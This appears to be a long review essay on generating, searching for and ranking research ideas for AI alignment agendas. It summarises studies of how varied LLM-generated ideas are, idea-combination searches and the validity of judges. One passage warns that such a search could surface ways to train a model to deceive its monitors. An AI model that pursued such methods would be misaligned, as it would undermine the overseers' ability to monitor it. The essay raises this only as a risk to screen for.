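Measuring range requires comparing whole sets of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and picked a few earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine newer models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and each proposed an idea.

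One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also labeled every idea, including its own, with one of seven motivations: a contradiction, a missing explanation, too narrow a scope, missing evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, or a need to connect separate literatures. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them. Connecting separate literatures motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas.

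Chen and colleagues summarise the spread with normalised entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas with motivation *i*, then

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*₇ log₂ *p*₇) / log₂ 7

Suppose that, of a model's eight ideas, four connect literatures, two supply a missing explanation, one supplies missing evidence and one addresses a risk. The shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, so the numerator is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75. Dividing by log₂ 7 (about 2.81) gives a score of 0.62. The score ranges from 0, when all the ideas have the same motivation, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all seven motivations.

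The human ideas scored 0.926, and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising 7 to the power of the score gives the number of equally common motivations that would produce the same entropy, which is about six for people and three or four for the models. The measure covers only kinds of motivation, so a model that proposed only connections would score 0 even if the connections were very different from each other.

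A narrow set can contain good ideas. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how precisely each idea identified an obstacle and how generic it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the published papers on both, yet nearly half of them were about connecting literatures. A reader might well be impressed by the first ten ideas and notice this pattern only after reading a hundred.

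Switching on extended reasoning raised the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also raised the share. A reworded prompt lowered it slightly for Qwen and raised it slightly for DeepSeek.

Different models also tended to arrive at similar ideas. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the Qwen and DeepSeek ideas for the same paper had an average similarity of 0.83. Their average similarities to the human idea were 0.72 and 0.78, respectively. A researcher who asks a second model for an independent suggestion may therefore get one that is less independent than expected.

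The gap was wider in the machine learning half of the data, which is more relevant to alignment. There, connecting literatures motivated 14% of the human ideas and 59 to 82% of the models' ideas. In *Nature Communications*, the figures were 10% and 24 to 54%.

However, published papers are a filtered sample of human ideas. Researchers abandon many projects, reviewers reject others, and authors often rewrite the motivation once they know the results. People may also think of connecting literatures half the time, but those projects seldom work out. For filtering to reduce their share from 50% to 12.1%, other ideas would have to reach publication about seven times as often. That difference seems too large for filtering to explain the whole gap, though it could explain some of it.

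The task itself may matter more. The models received a few abstracts and had to base one idea on them alone, which encourages them to connect the abstracts. The researchers who wrote the published papers could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading. A fair control would give researchers the same abstracts and an hour to propose an idea, and they might connect the abstracts too. Without that control, the study shows that models given this task produce a narrow set of ideas, but not how much of the narrowness comes from the models.

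### Prompts that widen the range

If models keep returning to the same few ideas, a structured method might help them as it is supposed to help people. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, using short briefs for designing things such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets. Some prompts guided the model through the steps of TRIZ, SCAMPER or another established method. Others, which the researchers wrote for AI, mostly told the model to go beyond conventional categories. The researchers measured an idea's novelty by how far it was in meaning from the nearest idea that a plain request had produced.

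| Type of prompt | Ideas per list | Mean novelty | Mean novelty of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (2 versions) | 19–24 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Brainstorming (3) | 15–30 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.57–0.62 |
| SCAMPER (1) | 12 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| TRIZ (4) | 9–12 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Written for AI (4) | 13–24 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.58–0.63 |

TRIZ made the models' ideas more novel on average but roughly halved the number of ideas. Vargas Hernandez and colleagues found a similar trade-off in people, though the number of ideas fell much less. One version of TRIZ had the highest average novelty of all 25 prompts. But the most novel individual ideas came from the prompts written for AI, partly because those prompts produced longer lists, which are more likely to contain something unusual. For someone who will read a whole list and keep only the best few ideas, a sentence telling the model to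 think outside the box may work as well as TRIZ.

Nobody rated the quality of the ideas, and none of the 25 prompts used a morphological box. The models' answers also stayed similar to one another, with a strong bias toward digital technology. A prompt can change all the models' usual answers without making those answers less alike.

The most promising technique resembles one column of a morphological box. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked a model to name five broad directions for a task, then had it generate 30 ideas in each. They also told it to make each idea stand out from other likely answers. They tested three models on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects.

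The sets of ideas became much more varied, and automatic measures of quality did not fall. On average, seven or eight of these ideas covered as many regions of meaning as 150 ideas from a plain request. With the instruction to stand out but no planning step, it took about 18 ideas. For GPT-5.4, the whole procedure used 1.6 times as much text as a plain request. Showing the model earlier ideas and asking for something different worked equally well but used 3.7 times as much.

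This is better evidence for laying out the options first than the experiments on student designers provided. But it only concerns how varied a set of ideas is, on tasks where almost any answer is acceptable, such as listing unusual uses for a shoe. The model also generates the five directions itself, so any direction it doesn't generate is missing from the set, just as agent foundations was missing from the box about supervision.

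For choosing agendas, the set that matters is the one spread across the whole field. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, first asked a small model to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and the titles of their papers. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same direction, and both pairs' directions concerned uncertainty in the analysis of medical images. Two pairs out of a possible 276 may seem harmless. At the same rate in a field of 600 people, though, each person would share a direction with about four others. (This is a rough guess, since it rests on only two pairs.)

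Their remedy is to choose the directions jointly. A model writes several candidates for each researcher from a detailed profile, and scores how well each candidate fits that person. The system then repeatedly picks the remaining candidate with the highest value of

fit − *λ* × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen)

where *λ* sets how much repetition counts. With *λ* at 0.1, a candidate with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.73. One with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.74, so the system prefers it.

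Xu and colleagues used a language model to suggest research directions for 95 AI researchers. The average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour was 0.704 when the model worked from brief profiles, 0.663 when each researcher got the best-fitting candidate from a detailed profile, and 0.608 when the system chose directions for all the researchers jointly. Choosing jointly lowered the average fit by only 0.1%. However, a model judged the fit, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether anyone would want to pursue the directions or succeed with them. A training programme for alignment researchers could use the same procedure with human mentors judging the fit, since it already receives all its participants' proposals together.

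### Generating ideas that later appeared

Another way to test a model without relying on reviewers' taste is to see how close it can get to ideas that researchers later published. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) did this with 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after screening out any that the models already recognised.

To identify the paper's idea, a model called the generator writes multiple-choice questions, such as which field the paper belongs to. It assigns a probability to each answer before a second model, which is given a summary of the paper, picks the right one. If the generator gave that answer a probability *p*, the question adds −log₂ *p* bits to the total, so less probable answers add more. An answer with a probability of 30% adds 1.74 bits. The process ends when a judge accepts that the generator has identified the paper's central object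 and how it works.

If the total is *K* bits, the generator would have had at least a 2⁻ᴷ chance of reaching the idea without help if it had drawn each answer at random from its own probabilities. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 10²¹. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were within two bits of it.

That number is weak evidence that models lack good ideas, because it is a lower bound and concerns one particular idea out of an enormous number of possible ones. A capable human researcher would also be very unlikely to come up with the idea of a specific paper from next summer, though Wen and colleagues did not measure how many bits a person would need. The bits are more useful for comparing models with each other. The test also rewards models for anticipating popular papers, which is close to the opposite of finding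 neglected ideas.

Although models favour the same kinds of motivation, they differ considerably in the specific ideas they can reach, so it is probably worth asking several. Picking one of the three best models at random for each attempt lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which makes the guaranteed chance about 18,000 times higher. Combining the models would hardly have helped if the same papers had been easy for all three. In a smaller test, combining two runs of Opus 5 reduced the figure by only about two bits.

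Some parts of an idea also took more bits than others. In Opus 5's successful runs, locating the field took about 12 of the 72 bits on average, and finding missing keywords, which were usually not among the model's first guesses, took 44. In one example, the generator had already described a shared library of skills for AI agents, but it still took 14 bits to specify that the paper organised the skills in an "ontology", a map of how they relate. A researcher who already has an unusual concept in mind may therefore get more from a model than one who asks it for an agenda from scratch.

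## Computer searches for plausible combinations nobody has tried

A computer can list every combination of a few hundred ideas and score each one, which avoids relying on the ideas that language models suggest repeatedly. To find neglected research, the search has to pick out combinations that make sense and that nobody is likely to try soon. Researchers have worked on the first requirement since the 1980s, but only recently on the second.

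### Two literatures that share a middle term

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of papers whose authors had no contact with each other. One set was about Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that Swanson noticed patients tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump together. The other set was about fish oil, which contains a fatty acid that reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, and *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes* reports that clinical trials later verified the link.

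This method became known as literature-based discovery. If some papers connect A with B, others connect B with C, and none connects A with C, a link between A and C is a hypothesis worth considering. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the phrase as published knowledge buried in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another.

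But almost everything in medicine shares a middle term with almost everything else. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the candidates for Raynaud's disease by their number of shared links, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th for that condition. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, points out that Swanson had both conditions, so his own interest and judgment may explain much of the selection.

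### Adding the scientists to the search

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a model of which discoveries current scientists are well placed to make. The model starts from a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and moves to a random paper that mentions it. It then picks a random author or material from that paper, moves to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. If these random walks often reach a material, scientists who study the property will probably come across that material through their reading or their colleagues.

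Using papers published before 2001, the model picked 50 of about 100,000 inorganic compounds for each of three electrical properties. About twice as many of its picks matched later discoveries as did picks from a method that used only the papers' text. Of the drugs it picked for COVID-19, 36 to 38% entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only method. A trial shows that experts thought a drug was worth testing, not that it worked, so these results mostly show that the model predicts what scientists will study.

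Sourati and Evans then reversed it to favour materials that looked relevant from the text but were many steps away from the property's researchers. They judged untested picks by scores calculated from physical theory or from data on how proteins interact. As they pushed the search further from existing scientists, the share of picks that scientists later published fell quickly. The average score took longer to fall, and for several properties it first rose above the average for published discoveries. A compound with a good score may still be impossible to make, but the scores did not depend on what scientists had chosen to study.

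### From papers to idea atoms

Artiles and colleagues adapted the approach to research on language models. A language model summarized the methods of each of their 16,068 papers in about two pages, then extracted 82,255 short, self-contained statements. A clustering program grouped statements that expressed the same idea, producing 273 groups that the researchers call idea atoms. One atom describes sparse autoencoders, and another describes loops in which a model trains on its own best answers. The average paper contains 3.4 atoms.

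A small neural network, the coherence model, learns which atoms occur in the same paper by predicting each of a paper's atoms from the ones before it, in random order. A combination of three atoms gets the score

*C* = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃) / 3

where each *p* is the probability the network gave to that atom. With probabilities of 5%, 20% and 10%, for example, *C* is ln(0.001)/3, or about −2.3. A score nearer to zero means that the combination looks more like a real paper.

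The availability model compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. Artiles and colleagues trained it by hiding a few atoms from an author's record and having the model match them to the rest of that record rather than to another author's. A combination's availability, *A*, is its median similarity to the ten closest authors, so one prolific generalist cannot determine the score. Unavailability is *U* = −*A*.

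The two scores have different scales, so the researchers convert both to z-scores. They then rank combinations by

*F* = (1 − *β*) *z*_C + *β* *z*_U

where *β* sets how much unavailability counts. The scores in this example are invented.

| Combination | *z*_C | *z*_U | *F* at *β* = 0 | *F* at *β* = 0.4 | *F* at *β* = 0.7 | *F* at *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
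| Unusual but plausible | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Close to nonsense | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.50 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.10 |

The familiar combination ranks first when only coherence counts. The unusual one ranks first when novelty has a weight of 0.4, and still does by a narrow margin at 0.7. The nearly nonsensical one ranks first at 0.9.

The 273 atoms form 3,353,896 possible triples, and the computer ranks them all in under fifteen minutes. Artiles and colleagues kept the top 300 at *β* = 0.7, which they chose because it gave the best balance of originality and coherence, as judged by models. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote each triple up as a proposal. One triple combined formal grammars, tests of whether a model's explanation is faithful to how it reached its answer, and self-improvement loops. The resulting proposal was to train a model on artificial problems whose correct answers a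 grammar guarantees, and to check at every round that its explanations were still faithful.

### Predicting the papers of 2025

To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 triples. They took the 10,000 highest-ranked triples, just under 1% of the total, and counted how many exactly matched a triple from a 2025 paper. The 2025 papers provided 2,424 triples to match. The researchers call 1,411 of these strictly novel because their three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

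| *β* | All matches (21 expected by chance) | Strictly novel matches (12 expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 (35.9 times chance) | 29 (2.35 times) |
| 0.4 | 453 (21.4 times) | 40 (3.24 times) |
| 0.6 | 31 (1.5 times) | 16 (1.3 times) |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 35.9 times chance is less impressive than it sounds because, with coherence alone, 733 of the 762 matches were combinations that had already appeared in earlier papers. Researchers unsurprisingly keep combining the same things, and knowing this does not help anyone find neglected work.

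The strictly novel matches are more relevant, and there were 29 of them, well above the 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability raised the number to 40. That gain is modest and may be partly luck, since Artiles and colleagues tried eleven values of *β*. Even with 40 matches, only one in every 250 combinations on the shortlist was a strictly novel one from 2025.

At 0.7, the setting that produced the proposals, the search found only 10 matches of any kind, about half as many as a random list would. This could mean that the search worked, because it is supposed to avoid what researchers are about to do, or equally that the combinations were worthless. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* describes this as a general weakness of tests against later papers, which cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from one that is simply new.

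A match also doesn't show that the research was good. Moreau makes this objection to tests that count later papers in which two terms appear together. Moreau's example is Ebola virus and professional burnout, which appear together in the medical literature. Three methods in one conference paper are a less arbitrary combination, but many conference papers are unimportant. Artiles and colleagues do report some encouraging examples. The triple for *Judge Decoding*, a 2025 paper on generating text faster that earned an oral presentation at a leading conference, ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first at *β* = 0.5. They regard the test as an early proxy and say the best evidence would be whether such directions eventually prove productive, which will take years.

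### Variety, quality and a drift towards interpretability

The search produced a clearly wider range of ideas than language models did. Artiles and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked for novel but feasible triples, either one per request or 300 in a single list. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. The score would be 1 if all 300 triples were identical and 300 if no two shared an atom.

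| Source of the triples | Vendi score | Mean human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search at *β* = 0.7 | 225 | 4.03 |
| Claude, one per request | 57 | 4.03 |
| Claude, single list | 198 | not rated |
| Gemini, one per request | 97 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, single list | 183 | not rated |
| Random | 250 | 3.75 |

Asking Claude for a single list closed most of the gap and takes one request instead of a research project. But 82% of the triples in Claude's list shared at least two atoms with another triple in the list, compared with 51% for the search.

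The human ratings are weak evidence. Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea from each source, so each average comes from only ten ratings. Overall, they rated the search's ideas as highly as Claude's. The search scored 3.90 on novelty and random triples scored 3.60, a difference well within the margin of error, so the raters may not have noticed the novelty the system was built to produce. Random triples also scored slightly higher overall than Gemini's ideas. Claude wrote up the proposals from all the sources, and a capable writer can make three unrelated ideas sound reasonable together.

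Most of the remaining evidence on quality comes from GPT-5.5's judgments. Artiles and colleagues had an automated research program develop ten ideas from each source into short reports, which GPT-5.5 compared in pairs. The search's reports had the best average rank, though the median report from Claude's ideas ranked slightly higher. In a separate check with 50 people, GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Model judges may well have biases that such a check would miss. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) notes that they tend to favour conventional ideas, which would put the search at a disadvantage. But when GPT-5.5 compared the original ideas, its instructions were to prefer coherent but unlikely ones, the same qualities the search optimises for.

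Two of the researchers also have a commercial interest, since they co-founded Tiptree Advanced Systems, which develops research-discovery tools and funded the study. They have published their code, so others can check the results.

In the same experiment, two of the ten ideas that Claude picked were about sparse autoencoders or similar interpretability methods, but after the research program had worked on them, eight of the ten reports were about such methods. The count rose from four to five for Gemini's picks and stayed at zero for the search's. The program ran on a Claude model in every case, so something about Claude's picks made them more likely to shift toward interpretability. Ten projects is a small sample, and newer models may behave differently. But an alignment group that relied on such a program could start with a varied set of projects and end up with mostly interpretability,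 which is already one of the field's larger areas.

### A simpler machine

Ramón Llull, a thirteenth-century philosopher, tried to generate knowledge by rotating disks marked with concepts and studying every combination. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, built a modern version with three disks, for a paper's theme, domain and method. It is in effect a morphological box, which a language model filled in from 7,483 conference papers. Its 682 themes, 633 domains and 866 methods give about 374 million combinations. One combination, from a shorter list that researchers wrote by hand, was "hindsight", "debate" and "reinforcement learning". Claude turned it into a proposal for AI systems that learn to argue by looking back on earlier debates, which would fit within scalable oversight.

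The machine does not score coherence or availability. It uses either the most common elements or random ones. Random elements produced titles with a wider range of words but less resemblance to the titles of later conference papers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the ideas were any good.

They also tested how much of real research a combination can capture. A language model broke down 99.5% of the papers' titles into a theme, a domain and a method. Given only those three elements, it produced a title similar to the original for just 16.4% of the papers. Some of the failures may only reflect different wording, since the test compared words, but the elements evidently leave out much of what makes a paper specific. Idea atoms carry more information than keywords because each describes how something works, but somebody still has to turn three of them into a research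 question.

Neither system can produce a concept missing from its papers. Zhao and colleagues add that some influential work rejects a combination that everyone accepts, such as a paper showing that a much-discussed phenomenon was a mirage. A search that rewards resemblance to published papers is poorly suited to finding such ideas.

### Availability as a measure of neglect

Headcount shows how many people work on a direction today. Availability is meant to estimate whether others would reach that direction on their own, which is often what a researcher choosing an agenda wants to know. Starting now on an idea that somebody else would have in two years gains at most two years, but starting on one that nobody else would have for fifteen could gain much more. That time matters in alignment because an idea that arrives after dangerous systems do may be useless.

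Sourati and Evans have some evidence that this kind of estimate works. For the three electrical properties, for COVID-19 and for most of the other diseases they studied, scientists took longer to discover materials that fewer of the relevant experts knew about. The evidence for language-model research is weaker. For each of 2,779 authors new to their model, Artiles and colleagues found three atoms that the author had used in separate papers but never together. Given an author's other work, the model scored that author's combination above another author's about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For papers that authors later wrote, the figure was about 55%. These results show that the score measures something, but it isn't accurate enough to trust on any single direction.

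Low availability is also only one cause of neglect. Like the neglected human genes, some small alignment agendas are well known, but few people want to work on them. Such an agenda might have a high availability score, and a search for unavailable ideas would then miss it.

### Searching alignment research

The first obstacle is a lack of material. The 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count would give 40 to 50 atoms, and between 10,000 and 20,000 triples, at roughly the ratio of papers to atoms that Artiles and colleagues had. Those papers would also leave out most of agent foundations, along with work that AI companies publish only on their own websites. Adding forum posts would help, but somebody would have to decide which posts count as research and match pseudonyms to people. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) lists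 the reliance on structured data and on manual curation among the field's unsolved problems, and biomedicine is far better organised than alignment.

A few people have begun to collect material for such a search. *A genealogy of AI safety* covers 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. It could help test whether a search would have anticipated a direction, but 18 directions are too few and too broad to recombine. Claude scored each paper's novelty for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which advises readers to give the scores little weight.

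Rare ideas would disappear first. The least common atom in the language-model study drew on seven papers, so an idea that two people had described in three forum posts would probably never become an atom. A lower threshold would keep it, but the models would have very few examples to learn from.

The community's small size causes a different problem. Because availability is a median over ten authors, a combination that all three people on the learning-theoretic agenda study every day could look as if nobody would think of it. Some combinations would look untried because people tried them, failed and never wrote it up. Alignment researchers also tend to read the same forums, so they know about many ideas they have never published on. Artiles and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried the random-walk method on AI research, where authors range so widely that paths through shared papers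 connect any atom to any other within two steps.

A more practical design would keep the large collection of language-model papers, add alignment posts to it, and search only for triples that include at least one alignment atom. This might find techniques from outside alignment that alignment researchers have overlooked. It would also need different atoms, because the existing ones were designed to describe methods, and a method is only part of an agenda. The theories of change in Arb Research's catalogue could supply some of the other parts.

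No such design would provide a score for value that is independent of what people have chosen to publish, as physics did for Sourati and Evans. Sebastian and Smalheiser (2023), in *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery*, argue that future systems must judge which gaps in a literature are worth bridging. A computer can make a reasonable start on that judgment for a thermoelectric material, but for a proposal to supervise systems more capable than people, it would have to rely on resemblance to earlier papers or on somebody's opinion.

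A search could also turn up combinations that researchers have avoided because they are dangerous. Artiles and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish these from combinations nobody has thought of. In alignment, an untried combination might be a better way to train a model to deceive its monitors, so people would have to screen the results before publishing them.

A cheap trial could test within a few weeks whether the search finds combinations that researchers are unlikely to think of themselves. Fifty alignment researchers would each write down ten directions they considered promising before seeing any of the search's output. If the search works, its top combinations should appear in those lists less often than other combinations with equally high coherence scores. A second group would then say which ideas they would spend a month on, without knowing where each idea came from.

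## How well ideas can be ranked before anyone tries them

A computer search or a language model can generate a thousand candidate directions for an alignment group in an afternoon, but the group can pursue only one or two. How much the long list helps depends on selection validity, the correlation *r* between a judge's scores for ideas before anyone tries them and the ideas' value once tried. The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose picks are no better than random.

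### Why a longer list needs a good judge

In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) name four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea is: the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which ones are good.

Suppose the ideas' values have a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, and that values and scores are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that average value rises in a straight line with score. An idea's value is then

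*V* = *μ* + *rσS* + *e*

where *S* is its score, in standard deviations above the average score, and *e* is whatever the score misses. Because *e* averages zero at every score, somebody who picks the top-scored idea selects for *S* and leaves *e* to chance. The pick is therefore worth *μ* + *rσm*ₙ on average, where *m*ₙ is the expected highest score among *n* independent ideas: 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the gain over an average idea, in standard deviations of value.

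| Selection validity | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| *r* = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| *r* = 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.94 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A method that improves the average idea helps even someone who chooses at random. But boxes, TRIZ and computer searches mostly add ideas or widen their spread, and the benefit from either is only proportional to *r*.

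Choosing from a thousand ideas at *r* = 0.3 gives a gain of 0.97, and choosing from ten at *r* = 0.6 gives 0.92. Skimming a thousand ideas for five minutes each takes about as long as studying ten for a day each, so if the extra study doubles *r*, the long list has almost no advantage. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the gain by 29%, about as much as raising *r* from 0.30 to 0.39.

The model also implies that anyone who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the idea they pick, and that they will overestimate it more when the list is longer. At *r* = 0.3, the best-scored of a thousand ideas has a score 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its value is only 0.97 standard deviations above average.

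### Similar ideas, rare successes and cheap trials

Real lists contain near-copies. When Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, which lowers *m*ₙ from about 3.6 to 2.7. Ideas can also differ in detail but succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption. If the values of any two ideas correlate at *ρ*, and so do their scores, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*), because what all the ideas share can't help anyone choose between them. At *ρ* = 0.75 the gain halves, so a thousand such ideas at *r* = 0.3 yield 0.49, hardly more than ten independent ones. This is a good argument for methods that produce more varied ideas, even when judges are poor.

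Longer lists do better when a few ideas have very large payoffs. Suppose an idea's payoff is *e*²ⱽ, with *V* again in standard deviations and *e* now the base of natural logarithms, so that the best 1% of ideas hold 37% of the total payoff. The idea picked from a thousand at *r* = 0.3 is then worth six times the average idea, compared with four times for the idea picked from ten at *r* = 0.6. A perfect judge choosing from the thousand would get about 120 times the average, so poor judgment also wastes far more when payoffs are this uneven. This calculation assumes that judges can tell excellent ideas from good ones as well as they can tell good from bad, which probably overrates them.

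Trying ideas helps most. Suppose a short trial has a validity of 0.8. If a group tries 20 randomly chosen ideas and keeps the best, its gain is 1.49. If a judge with an *r* of 0.3 first picks the 20 from a list of a thousand, the gain rises to about 2.1, more than twice the gain from the judge alone.

Even an unfinished trial can help rank ideas. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model forecast which AI training run in a group would finish best, after the runs had used a fifth of their budget. Continuing only that run gave a final result close to the group's best, with at least a third less training budget than continuing the runs then in the lead would have needed. But a training run's early scores measure the same thing as its final score, while an alignment agenda's first results may measure something quite different from what eventually makes it valuable.

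### How well people choose

People are not very good at choosing among their own ideas. In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe report that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but that earlier research found no link between the number of ideas people produce and the quality of those they select. In the model, *m*ₙ grows but *r* is close to zero. In *After the brainstorm* (2009), the same researchers conclude from several experiments that people need the right selection criteria as well as creative ideas.

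Thinking harder does not necessarily help people pick better ideas. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* describes two experiments in which some participants chose by intuition and others by deliberation. Only the intuitive group picked ideas that were more creative and original than the pool's average. But their picks were no more useful than the deliberators', and usefulness is closer to what someone choosing a research agenda needs.

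Girotra and colleagues used a more demanding measure of quality. For each product idea, they collected about 20 ratings from a web panel and surveyed roughly 40 consumers on whether they would buy the product. As in the earlier brainstorming experiments, groups whose members first worked alone produced more ideas than groups that worked together throughout. They were also better at picking out their best ideas, though neither kind of group did this well.

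These participants were judging consumer products and the like. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers in their own field, checking the predictions of 25 researchers who work on language against actual experimental results. For each of 45 pairs of methods, five of the researchers predicted which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time.

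Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time. The pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of the test set, and there were only 45 of them, so the researchers' true accuracy could be above 60%. Even so, the result is poor evidence for trusting an expert's intuition about which method will work.

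### AI safety researchers judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most relevant study for alignment. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The study had no outcomes to compare the scores with, so it could measure only how much the researchers agreed. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better.

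Agreement between judges limits how valid their scores can be. If two judges each have a validity of *r* and make independent errors, their scores correlate at *r*². In the same model, two sets of scores that put a share *p* of pairs in the same order correlate at sin(π(*p* − ½)). When *p* is 53%, that correlation is about 0.09, which implies a validity of about 0.3. If the researchers also made some of the same errors, which seems likely, their validity was lower still. The estimate is rough because 370 comparisons are compatible with a true agreement of 58%, which would raise the ceiling to 0.5.

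Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards, but these made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues discarded the other comparisons, which is workable when building a test, but someone choosing an agenda has to rank the difficult candidates too.

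The transcripts of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these disagreements, since each proposal got only about ten minutes of reading and discussion, by the estimate of a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE*. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The same disputes divide the field into agendas, and another hour of reading is unlikely to settle them.

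A single model wrote all the proposals, so they were probably also more alike in quality than real ones, which makes agreement harder. The ceiling for a mixed set of proposals written by people could be well above 0.3.

### Training models to judge

A language model can score a thousand ideas, so even a modest *r* would be useful. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 existing automatic judges and trained a new one on 19,670 pairs of ideas. It checked the judges against conference decisions and reviewers' scores for one set of papers, and against citation counts for another. The judges received only a summary of each paper's idea and plan, without its results.

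Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older methods whose benchmark results were known, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Baig and colleagues tested current models, without special training, on the 92 pairs where researchers' preferences were clearest. The last column of this table gives each result as a correlation, calculated with the formula above.

| Study | Measure of truth | Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Implied *r* |
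|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Peer review | Best existing judge | 62.8% | 0.39 |
| | | Their trained judge | 67.8% | 0.53 |
| | Citations | Best existing judge | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| | | Their trained judge | 72.4% | 0.65 |
| Baig and colleagues | Safety researchers' preferences | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 0.31 |
| Wen and colleagues | Benchmark results | Experts, 45 pairs | 48.9% | about 0 |
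| | | Trained GPT-4.1, same pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| | | Trained GPT-4.1, all 1,585 pairs | 77% | 0.75 |

Several of these correlations overstate how well an ordinary list of ideas could be ranked, because the researchers chose pairs that were far apart in citations or ratings. Xin and colleagues required one paper to have at least twice the citations of the other, after adjusting for age. Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points on a five-point scale, and they estimate that researchers agree with one another on those pairs 77% of the time. Fable 5's 60% is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 erred mainly by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions.

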